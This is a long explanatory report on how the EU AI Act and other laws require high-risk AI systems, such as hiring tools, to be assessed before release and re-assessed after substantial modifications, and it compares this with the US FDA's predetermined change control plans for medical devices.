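# Evaluating high-risk AI systems before release and after changes: when re-assessment is required and whether results must be published

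## What is assessed, by whom and when

Some laws require developers of AI systems that could seriously harm people to assess them before release and again after certain changes. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about which changes should require a new assessment, and about whether the public should see the results.

Whether a system must be re-assessed and whether the results must be published are separate questions. A law could require a new assessment after every update and keep them all secret, or require a company to publish one report and never assess the system again. Suppose a company makes software that ranks job applicants. It tests the software for accuracy and bias, files the test reports, declares that the product meets the law and sells it to a supermarket chain. Eight months later, it retrains the ranking model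 on newer applications and replaces the language model that reads the CVs. The test reports now describe a version that nobody uses. The first question is whether the company must assess the tool again. The second is whether the old and new reports should be open to a regulator, the supermarket or an applicant whom the software ranked last.

Under the AI Act, the employer must tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk system. If the resulting decision adversely affects the applicant, they have a right to a clear explanation from the employer of the system's role in it. The system's provider gives the employer instructions for use, which must state the accuracy the provider measured. The full test reports stay in the provider's technical documentation, which it keeps for the authorities for ten years.

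### Which systems count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of its role in a regulated product or because of how it is used. The product rule covers AI that is a safety component of a product in one of the sectors listed in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product, if the sector's own law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The use rule covers uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates falls under employment.

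A provider can exempt its system from the list by showing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider must document its reasons and register the system, though since July 2026 the registration no longer includes a summary of those reasons. A system that profiles people can never be exempt. In EU data protection law, profiling includes the automated use of personal data to predict someone's performance at work, so a tool that scores applicants is very unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

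Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of draft guidelines that the Commission issued in 2026, a system like the hiring tool remains high-risk even if a human recruiter approves each ranking, because human involvement does not change its purpose. A vendor also cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting the tool into a CV reader and a separate scorer and calling each harmless. If their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the Commission would treat them as one system.

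The July 2026 amendment narrowed the test for products. A component now has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety does not qualify. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that AI whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component.

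### Provider and deployer

The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. In the example, the supermarket chain is the deployer and the software company is the provider, which has nearly all the assessment duties. The software company must run a quality management system, write the technical documentation, carry out or commission the conformity assessment, and take corrective action if the product is later found not to meet the requirements. The supermarket must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works, and tell its workers and the applicants about it.

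Some deployers must also assess how their own use of the system will affect fundamental rights before they begin, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. This duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers, so for most private hiring the Act requires only the provider's assessment.

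A deployer becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to it (roughly, an unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose), or turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is. A supermarket could do the last of these by instructing a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The original maker must then hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

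### Standards, declaration and CE mark

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements are broad. For example, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand and "appropriate to the intended purpose", but the Act contains no figure for how accurate or fair a hiring tool must be.

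Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. European standards organisations write these technical documents at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. If the standards are not delivered, the Commission can, under certain conditions, adopt common specifications with the same effect.

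When the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. This short document names the system and the provider, lists any standards used, and states that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. The provider then affixes the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, in digital form for software supplied online. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. A CE mark without a number on a hiring tool therefore means that only the vendor has vouched for the tool's compliance.

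### The two routes for listed uses

For seven of the eight listed areas, hiring included, the provider assesses its own system. The Act calls this route internal control, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the amended law, shows how brief it is:

1. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act. That system consists of its written procedures for design, testing, data, changes and monitoring.
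2. It examines its own technical documentation and judges whether the AI system meets the requirements.
3. It checks that the way it developed the system, and its arrangements for monitoring the system after release, match the documentation.

No one outside the company has to read any documentation before the product goes on sale. An authority may later demand proof of conformity, but only if it has a reason.

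The other route brings in a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the work:

1. The provider applies to one notified body of its choice and submits its quality procedures and technical documentation.
2. The notified body assesses the quality management system and gives a reasoned decision.
3. It examines the documentation, with full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant. It can demand more evidence or more tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. It may inspect the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after every other reasonable means has failed.
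4. It issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If the training data were the problem, the provider must retrain the system before it applies again.
5. After release it audits the provider periodically, and may test the certified system again.

The routes also differ in when a system must be re-assessed. A provider with a certificate must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The certificate lasts at most four years for a listed use and five for AI in a regulated product, and renewing it requires a re-assessment. Internal control produces no certificate, so there is no expiry date to trigger a re-assessment. The company in the example decides for itself whether its retrained model is different enough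 to need a new assessment.

Of the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition, can require assessment by a notified body. The provider may still choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, but it must use a notified body if none exist or if it has applied them only in part. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Until it does, providers of hiring, credit or benefits systems carry out their own conformity assessments, including any repeat assessments.

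### AI inside regulated products

The maker of a medical device that contains high-risk AI follows the assessment procedure in medical-device law. That assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements, so the device does not go through either procedure separately. The same applies to toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and the other product groups in Section A of Annex I. If a system belongs to such a product and also appears on the list of uses, the product's procedure applies.

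Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside assessor, if it has applied harmonised standards in full. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, provided the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Manufacturers in some sectors may therefore lawfully avoid third-party assessment, even though a product's AI is high-risk only if the product's law calls for such assessment.

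Section B of Annex I covers sectors with their own approval systems, including motor vehicles, railways, marine equipment and parts of aviation. Most of the AI Act does not apply to these sectors directly. Instead, the EU is to write corresponding requirements into each sector's rules. The amendment moved only machinery into Section B. Medical devices stayed in Section A, and aviation was already in Section B, although the amendment also changed the aviation regulation. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation, reflecting the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, quality management, monitoring and incident reporting. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

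AI systems covered by the eleven product laws left in Section A may also face lighter duties. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where these laws already give equal or better protection, so that it can limit the overlapping AI Act obligations.

### Assessing a system and evaluating a model

All of this applies to systems with a specific purpose. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model that reads CVs in the hiring tool, has no single purpose, because other companies can build it into a tutoring service, a coding assistant or a tool for triaging emergency calls. Its developer must keep technical documentation for the model instead of making a declaration of conformity and affixing a CE mark. Some models pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks that stem from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Their documentation must describe in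 detail the developer's evaluations, including criteria, metrics and results, and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

The two exercises cover different risks. A developer can test thoroughly whether its model would help someone carry out a cyberattack and learn nothing about whether a ranking tool built on that model marks down older applicants. The hiring company's assessment does not show what the model could do when others use it. The exercises are connected because the hiring company relies on its supplier's model. It must agree in writing with the supplier on the information and technical access it needs, and when the supplier replaces the model, the hiring tool may behave differently even if the hiring company has not changed its own code.

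If one company makes both the model and the hiring tool, the Commission's AI Office instead of the national authority supervises the tool. The company still does its own assessment of the tool.

### When the rules begin

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but those on high-risk systems have not yet begun. The amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

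| System | Who assesses it before release | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and other listed uses except biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied standards or common specifications | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and other Section A products | Whoever the product's own procedure requires | 2 August 2028 |
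| AI in machinery | Whoever the machinery procedure requires | 2 August 2028, through new machinery rules |

The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to standards and national authorities not being ready in time. Because of the delay, there is no evidence yet on how the European assessments work in practice.

Systems already on the market when the rules begin are also exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A system qualifies if the provider sold or put into service the first unit of that type and model before the rules began. A vendor that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design can therefore keep selling it to private employers without ever assessing it under the Act. For these older systems, a significant design change can trigger a first assessment as well as a repeat. The exemption ends on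 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

### The competing views

There are four competing views on when to assess a system. The European rule is to assess it before release and again after a substantial change. Medical-device regulators have developed an alternative in which the maker describes future changes at the outset, with tests and limits, and the regulator approves them together with the product. A third view is that general-purpose models, which developers update often and which have no fixed use, should be tested again when their capabilities or risks change. The fourth would replace mandatory assessment at release with monitoring, incident reports and liability for harm.

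One view on publication is that developers should publish their assessment results so that buyers, researchers and the people affected can check them. The other is that developers should give the full results only to regulators and, where necessary, to customers, to protect trade secrets and security.

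## Assess before release and again after a substantial change: the European rule

A conformity assessment is evidence about one version of a product. When the hiring company signs its declaration, it vouches for a particular ranking model, trained on particular applications and tested for a particular use. If the company later replaces that model, a regulator can learn little about the new one from the old test reports. The new model may well be better, but the old tests can't show that. This is the strongest reason for requiring the company to assess its product again.

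Fairness between companies is another reason to require re-assessment after a substantial change. A firm that launches a new hiring tool must assess it first. If updates never required re-assessment, a competitor could assess a simple tool that scores typing tests, then update it over a year into a full ranking system that no one had assessed.

The European rule is meant to prevent this without requiring a new assessment for every bug fix. A change that meets the legal test of a "substantial modification" makes the system legally new, so the provider must assess it again. After a smaller change, the provider only has to continue monitoring the system and keep its documentation current.

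### The definition, condition by condition

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It is a change to the AI system.
2. It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
3. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
4. It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

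Re-assessment is required only after a change to the system itself, so changes in the world around it don't trigger one. Ferrario's *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. If an outbreak of respiratory disease brings in a different mix of patients from the one in the training data, the software may perform worse. But nobody has modified it, so the problem falls under the provider's monitoring rather than re-assessment.

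The system's boundary is harder to define. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written by the information-systems professor Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, sorts changes into four layers. A provider can alter the model itself, for instance by fine-tuning it. It can alter the surrounding system by connecting new tools or data sources or by rewriting the model's standing instructions. It can loosen or replace safeguards such as output filters. The fourth layer is organisational and includes changes to who oversees the system. A supermarket that stops having a recruiter check the rankings leaves the software unchanged but may undo the human oversight on which the assessment relied.

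The condition about timing does not restrict development before release, but companies also test new versions on live users. If the vendor routes 5% of incoming applications through an updated model to compare it with the current one, CERRE notes that this could count as either research on the new version or deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate regulated route for such testing, which requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved, so a vendor that tries a new model on real applicants without meeting these requirements is taking a legal risk.

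The condition the provider controls most is whether it foresaw the change. Changes that it planned and assessed at the outset do not count as substantial, and Article 43(4) confirms this for systems that continue to learn after release. As CERRE points out, the provider can therefore assess a narrow product with less initial work and face re-assessment often, or do more work at the start to cover a wider range of later versions.

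The words "compliance is affected" are the least precise part of the definition. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is broader than the definition. It says a new assessment is appropriate whenever a change "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. Read literally, that would cover a hiring tool moved to a new operating system even if every applicant kept the same rank. Under either wording, a provider often cannot tell whether a retrained model still meets its accuracy and bias thresholds until it has tested the model, so it must do part of the assessment to find out whether an assessment is due.

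The definition also does not distinguish between changes that improve compliance and changes that worsen it. On a literal reading, an update that makes the tool fairer to older applicants and one that makes it less fair could both "affect" compliance, because both change how the tool performs against the requirements.

### The Blue Guide test

The Act's drafters took the concept from general EU product law, and the Commission's "Blue Guide" of 2022, a non-binding handbook on that law, helps to narrow it. According to CERRE, the guide treats a modified product as a new product when three criteria are met:

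1. The modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
2. The product now poses a different kind of hazard, or a greater risk, under the EU law that covers it.
3. Someone makes the modified product available or, where relevant, puts it into service.

The risk criterion covers an update that makes the system fairer. If the update does not increase the risk or create a new hazard, the product remains the same. The guide has a parallel test for software, under which updates and repairs can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. EU machinery and cybersecurity laws contain similar definitions.

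The guide does not resolve every case under the AI Act. It describes risk in terms of hazards, which suits a lift or a saw better than a tool that ranks applicants, where the main danger is unfair treatment. An update can make such a tool more accurate on average but less accurate for one group of applicants, and the guide gives no method for deciding whether the overall risk has increased. The guide is also less strict than the Act about modified products that are not transferred to anyone else. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment even if the current deployer just keeps using the modified system.

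### What the provider must do again

A substantial modification requires a full new conformity assessment. For the hiring tool, the provider repeats the internal-control procedure, updates the technical documentation and signs a declaration for the modified system. A full assessment may involve much less new testing than the term suggests. CERRE cites the Blue Guide's position that a manufacturer need not repeat tests or write new documentation for aspects that the modification does not affect.

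How much of the earlier evidence remains valid depends on the kind of change. If the company adds a feature that analyses video interviews, its tests of login security and record-keeping may still hold, but the accuracy and bias tests, the data documentation and the instructions for recruiters will need new work. Less evidence remains valid after the ranking model is retrained, because retraining can change any applicant's score. The company then has to redo any test whose results depend on scores, even though the screens and the database are the same. The provider also needs grounds for calling an aspect unaffected, and sometimes only another test can provide them.

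Reusing evidence partly addresses the complaint about cost. A company that has automated its accuracy and bias tests can run them cheaply on each new version. Studies with people, such as a trial of whether recruiters notice and correct bad rankings, are slower and more expensive, and may have to be repeated for a new model.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Whoever makes the change must re-assess the system, so a supermarket that retrains the hiring tool on its own staff records may have to produce the documentation and sign the declaration itself. Article 25 applies the same rule to distributors, importers and other third parties (activeMind.legal, *Article 25*). A firm that puts its own name on someone else's system may contract with the original provider to divide the obligations differently.

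A firm also becomes the provider if it gives a general chat system a high-risk purpose, even without changing the underlying software. In one of CERRE's cases, a company's recruiting tool sends such a system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons.

The position is less clear when no one decides to build anything. In another of CERRE's cases, a company licenses a chat assistant for all its employees. HR staff rank candidates by hand, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates' skills and degrees. At some point these habits may amount to using the assistant to evaluate applicants. A low threshold could turn thousands of ordinary employers into providers without their knowing it, while a high one could let an employer get most of the effect of a ranking tool without any assessment. The assistant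 never had a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed baseline for comparison.

The company that built a system may not find out that a customer has modified it. CERRE observes that the Act does not appear to require the customer to notify the company. A supplier that serves many customers over the internet may have no practical way to see what they do with its product.

### Systems already on the market

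The exemption for high-risk systems released before the rules begin ends when a system undergoes "significant changes" in its design, according to the amended Article 111 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces describes a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Lawyers can therefore use most of the reasoning above, but it fits imperfectly in two ways.

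The recital refers to changes in "design or intended purpose", while the article mentions only design. Suppose a retailer buys a hiring tool in November 2027 and in 2029 starts using it, unaltered, to choose employees for promotion. The tool could stay outside the Act under the article's wording, but the recital suggests that the new purpose brings it in. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but cannot override its articles, so the retailer would have a serious argument that the tool remains outside the Act.

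The other difficulty is that older systems have no baseline for judging changes. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment, and older systems never had that assessment. Their providers can use old design documents and contracts instead, but these were not written to specify which future changes were acceptable.

### Five changes to a hiring tool

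CERRE applies the definition to an example in which a retailer's hiring tool has passed an assessment for a specific purpose, ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a defined skills profile. The retailer or the vendor then changes something.

In the clear case, the retailer's HR department starts using the tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate it. In CERRE's version, the department also adds a feature that judges candidates from video recordings. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification unless the initial assessment anticipated them. Using the tool for promotion decisions would probably be enough without the video feature, because it moves the tool from one listed high-risk use to another. The retailer becomes the provider because it made the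 change.

Extending the tool to all the retailer's job vacancies is a less clear case. The software and data stay the same, and the purpose was always recruitment. But the Act defines intended purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use, and the vendor assessed the tool for entry-level shop jobs. A profile that predicts who will do well at a checkout may not predict who will manage a warehouse well. However, the definition of substantial modification begins with a change to the system, and the retailer has changed only where it uses the tool. CERRE says the Commission should give guidance on expansion within a single listed use. The answer will depend largely on how the vendor described the purpose. "Ranking job applicants" would cover the warehouse manager, provided the vendor had tested the tool that broadly.

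In this variant, the retailer's HR department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The code and purpose stay the same, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups. If the vendor's assessment provided for annual retraining and set limits on those shifts, a retrained model within the limits should not be a substantial modification. If the assessment did not cover retraining, whether the change is substantial depends on test results that the HR department may not have the skill or data to produce. If it is substantial, the retailer would become the provider because it did the retraining.

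New score weights raise the opposite problem, because nobody touches the code or the training data. The HR department uses the vendor's settings page to change how much each factor counts and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. If the vendor tested the tool with weekend availability counting for 10% of the score and the retailer raises it to 50%, parents and other carers could fall sharply down the ranking. Letting customers choose a value is different from assessing the tool at that value, though the retailer can argue that the vendor foresaw the change because it built the settings page. The clearest solution would be for the vendor to test a range of weights, state the range in the instructions and block anything outside it.

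The example closest to a clear case of substantial change is the vendor installing a newer version of the general-purpose model inside the tool, which significantly affects how accurately the tool predicts. Accuracy is one of the Act's requirements, so the change looks substantial unless the vendor planned for it.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) sets out, with an Italian bank, a recruitment pipeline that illustrates the technical reason for reassessing a system after a change. The system extracts information from each CV, turns it into a list of numbers and ranks candidates by how similar their numbers are to those for the job description. A third-party model can do the work at several of these stages. A new model may produce different numbers throughout, so a similarity score of 0.7 may not mean what it meant before,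 and a cut-off chosen for the old scores may let through a different group of people.

The vendor is responsible for showing that the tool still complies, but it may not know what its supplier changed. Punzi and colleagues find that companies building on someone else's model struggle to get the technical information they need, both before release and afterwards. The vendor can still test the finished tool from the outside, but it will find it harder to explain a drop in accuracy or document training data it has never seen.

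### Small updates that add up

A rule that applies to each change separately can miss a large change made in small steps. In the invented series below, the hiring company tracks the ratio of its tool's shortlisting rate for applicants over 50 to its rate for younger ones. A ratio of 1 means both groups have the same chance of being shortlisted. The company treats any update that moves the ratio by 0.03 or less as routine.

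| Version | Change | Ratio | Shift from previous version | Shift from assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed | None | 0.95 | – | – |
| Update 1 | Retraining on spring applications | 0.93 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Update 2 | New CV reader | 0.91 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Update 3 | Adjusted score weights | 0.89 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Update 4 | Retraining on autumn applications | 0.87 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
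| Update 5 | Minor upgrade of the language model | 0.84 | −0.03 | −0.11 |

Each of the five updates passes, but the total shift is almost four times the company's limit. If the tool shortlists 20% of younger applicants throughout, the share of older applicants it shortlists falls from 19% to 16.8%, or 220 fewer people in every 10,000. If the company had made all five changes in one release, its rule would have flagged them.

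The Act's text partly supports comparing each version with the assessed one, since the initial assessment is the reference point for what the provider foresaw. But the definition of substantial modification also refers to "a change" and its result, which lets a provider examine each update separately. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has together become a substantial modification, but says regulators should weigh this against the extra burden on companies.

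Checking changes that a company can measure need not take much work. The company can keep the assessed version, run it and the current version on the same test set, and compare the results. Cumulative changes of purpose are harder to catch this way, because each new use may need a test that did not exist at the start. CERRE also leaves open how often the check should take place and who should do it. Biometric systems with a notified body's certificate already undergo a rough form of this check when the certificate expires.

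### Systems that feed one another

CERRE's hospital example shows a gap that checking each product periodically would not close. Four AI systems from different vendors work in sequence. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses. System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm if their condition worsens, with tighter alarm limits for those System A rated high-risk. System D uses System C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

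System A's vendor then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor planned the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But a patient who would once have been rated high-risk may now fall into a lower class, and System C will then apply looser alarm limits that its vendor chose for the old classes. System C can become worse at spotting deterioration although nobody has altered it, and the error can pass on to System D.

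The Act helps with this through the written agreements between suppliers and providers, and by requiring a provider's monitoring after release to cover interaction with other AI systems where relevant. System C's vendor therefore cannot ignore the source of its inputs, but it has difficulty finding out in time that System A has changed. The hospital is best placed to see the whole chain, but it did not build any of the four systems and may lack the data to test them together.

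Treating the whole chain as one system would show the combined risk, but it would also make someone responsible for products from four competing companies. A requirement to warn downstream users before an update would be less ambitious and easier to enforce. The definition of substantial modification concerns a change to one system, so neither measure follows from it, and the objection is correct on this point.

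### Changes kept just under the threshold

Companies have a financial reason to keep changes below the threshold for re-assessment. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17%. These figures cover compliance in general, so a re-assessment that reuses old evidence should cost less. The incentive remains, particularly for hiring tools, where the company that would pay for a new assessment also decides whether one is necessary.

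Yew and colleagues study conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. In one of their precedents, Chrysler designed the wheel spacing of a 2001 car so that it would count as a light truck and face less demanding American environmental rules. A software company could similarly split a major update into five releases, or describe a new function as an improvement to an old one. This is a prediction, since Yew and colleagues found little documentation of such behaviour under the AI Act, and there can be none yet for the re-assessment of high-risk systems because those duties have not begun.

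Clearer rules would help honest companies comply but could also help others avoid re-assessment. CERRE recommends lists of changes that do and do not qualify as substantial, supported where feasible by numerical thresholds. A company that knows the limit is 0.03 can plan a series of updates at 0.029. A vague standard is harder to evade so precisely, but it gives companies more room to argue afterwards about whether a change qualified. Combining numerical limits with a comparison against the assessed version would close the easiest loophole, which is splitting a large change into small updates.

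A provider's technical documentation must describe the relevant changes made to a system over its life. An authority investigating a complaint can therefore review the changes together and ask why the provider considered each one minor. This check works only if the authority investigates and the provider recorded its reasons at the time.

Setting the threshold too low creates the opposite danger. Suppose the hiring company discovers that its tool underrates people with career breaks and has a correction ready. If the correction triggers weeks of assessment, the company may postpone it, and the tool will keep underrating those applicants. CERRE warns against reading the rule so broadly that it discourages improvements. Its work had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrower rule, but the concern is still sound.

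### When is an updated system still the same?

Ferrario argues that all these disputes depend on what makes an updated system the same system as before, a question the Act never answers explicitly. The triage software shows why the question is difficult. After the outbreak, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. It adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, and a feature that explains how different facts would have changed a patient's priority. Hospital engineers make further changes outside the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy stays stable, but clinicians notice that the explanations have become empty and no longer help them talk to families. The provider insists that the system is the same, while many clinicians believe it is a different one that needs a full re-assessment.

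Ferrario's answer borrows from a philosophical account of human-made objects, in which an object's identity depends on its purpose and the standards it must meet in its setting, not on its parts. On this account, an AI system remains the same system from one date to another if its function (such as sorting patients), trustworthiness profile and trustworthiness level all stay the same. The profile is the documented set of commitments on matters such as accuracy, fairness and explanation. The level is a combined measure of how well the system meets those commitments at a given time.

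Under this test, the triage software has probably become a new system even though its accuracy stayed stable, because the fairness constraints and explanations changed its profile. The provider could avoid that result if it had planned the changes in advance and the overall level had not fallen.

The Act already covers the function, through intended purpose, and the profile, through its requirements. In Ferrario's view, it lacks a combined level that an auditor can measure. He proposes dividing the scale into a few bands, such as high, medium and low. A provider should consider re-assessment when the system moves from one band to another, but not for small movements within a band. This would prevent a brief dip in one measure from triggering the whole procedure and give authorities a common record to check.

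A combined score can also hide a change that should trigger an assessment. Suppose a hiring tool has an accuracy of 0.90 and a fairness ratio of 0.95, which average 0.925. An update raises accuracy to 0.94 but cuts the fairness ratio to 0.85, so the average falls only to 0.895. If the permitted band extends down to 0.88, the tool still counts as the same system, even though it now treats older applicants noticeably worse. Ferrario accepts that the choice of measures and weights depends on the context and the designer, and wants providers to declare and justify it. An auditor could then object to the weights, but disclosed weights can still be wrong. The Act's requirements also apply separately, so doing well on one does not excuse failing another. A combined score could be used as an additional trigger for reassessment, but it would be unsafe to rely on it alone.

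The proposal is conceptual, and Ferrario does not present it as a validated compliance procedure. It may be more immediately useful for comparing copies of a system at the same moment. If a vendor sells one hiring tool to twelve retailers under different names and settings, and one copy is found to discriminate, an authority must decide whether the finding applies to the other eleven. The Act has no explicit test for this for systems on its list of high-risk uses. Under Ferrario's proposal, evidence about one copy would apply to another only if both have the same purpose, commitments and measured performance.

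### The promised guidelines

Official examples could settle many of the doubtful cases. The Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification (*Article 96*). In November 2025 the Commission listed them among the guidance it was preparing, and the notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* promised them for 2026. CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and there is no sign that they have appeared since.

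The duties do not apply to providers of listed systems until December 2027, but providers are already designing products and drafting assessments. A company cannot sensibly decide how broad its first assessment should be without knowing which updates will count as substantial changes.

### Triggers in other countries

Lawmakers elsewhere have chosen different events to trigger an assessment. The entries below describe the laws as adopted, and later amendments or implementing rules may have changed them. Colorado's entry describes the 2024 version of its law, which the legislature later postponed to 30 June 2026. Lawmakers have since taken up bills to replace it.

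| Jurisdiction and law | Assessment before release or use | Trigger for another assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Senate Bill 24-205 (2024) | Deployer's impact assessment of a high-risk system | Every year, and within 90 days of a deliberate change that creates a new foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | Operator checks whether its AI is "high-impact" and must make an effort to assess effects on fundamental rights | None stated in the Act itself |
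| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence (in force March 2026) | Conformity assessment of a high-risk system | Significant changes during use |
| China, security-assessment rules for internet services (2018) | Security assessment of services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people | New functions, or new technology or growth in users that greatly increases that ability |

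## Approve planned changes in advance: the medical-device approach

A company that sells diagnostic software usually knows from the start that it will retrain the model. US medical-device law lets the company submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make and the tests each one must pass. The regulator reviews this plan together with the device, and the company can then release any update that follows the plan without a new application.

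A medical model that stays the same can become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners, treat different patients and change their procedures. If every retraining requires a new application, the maker has a reason to leave the old model in use. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of EU device law, reports that the paperwork and cost of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell models that never change. The surgical society SAGES, in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, warns that without change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements that would help patients.

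A second review may also add little. If the regulator has already accepted annual retraining as a suitable kind of change and approved the test data, measures and pass marks, it only remains to check whether the results meet the pass marks. Fixing the test in advance has an advantage over a later review, because the company cannot see disappointing results and then choose a measure that makes the update look better.

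### The statute

*Data over dialogue* (2025) describes what writers on medical AI call "the update problem". Regulators had designed their procedures for products that do not evolve, such as drugs. With a learning model, a regulator must either authorise only the version it examined or permit the sale of something that will change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed change plans as a solution in 2019. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Code, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*).

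Medical devices reach the US market by two main routes. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective. Many others need only "510(k)" clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale (the "predicate"). On either route, a significant change normally requires a new submission. Section 515C removes that requirement if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has approved or cleared.

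The FDA can accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot sell an inadequate device by promising to improve it later. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The agency may require the plan to include performance requirements for the changes, updated labelling, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

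Another provision stops unreviewed updates from becoming the baseline for new products. A company seeking clearance for a new device must compare it with the predicate as the FDA originally authorised it, before any changes were made under a plan. A changed version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### What a plan contains

The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It recommends the same three parts as FDA's December 2024 edition, which explains them in detail:

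1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should achieve. It also states how often updates will happen, whether software or people will install them, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the acceptance criteria, meaning the results that an update must achieve before release.
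3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. It also considers how one change affects another and what happens if the company makes them all.

The FDA's guidance is not binding, but it indicates what the agency will accept. The agency recommends that companies plan a limited number of specific changes that they can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, supporting more scanner models, and improving performance for a group of patients on whom the company previously had too little data. Planned changes must stay within the device's intended use.

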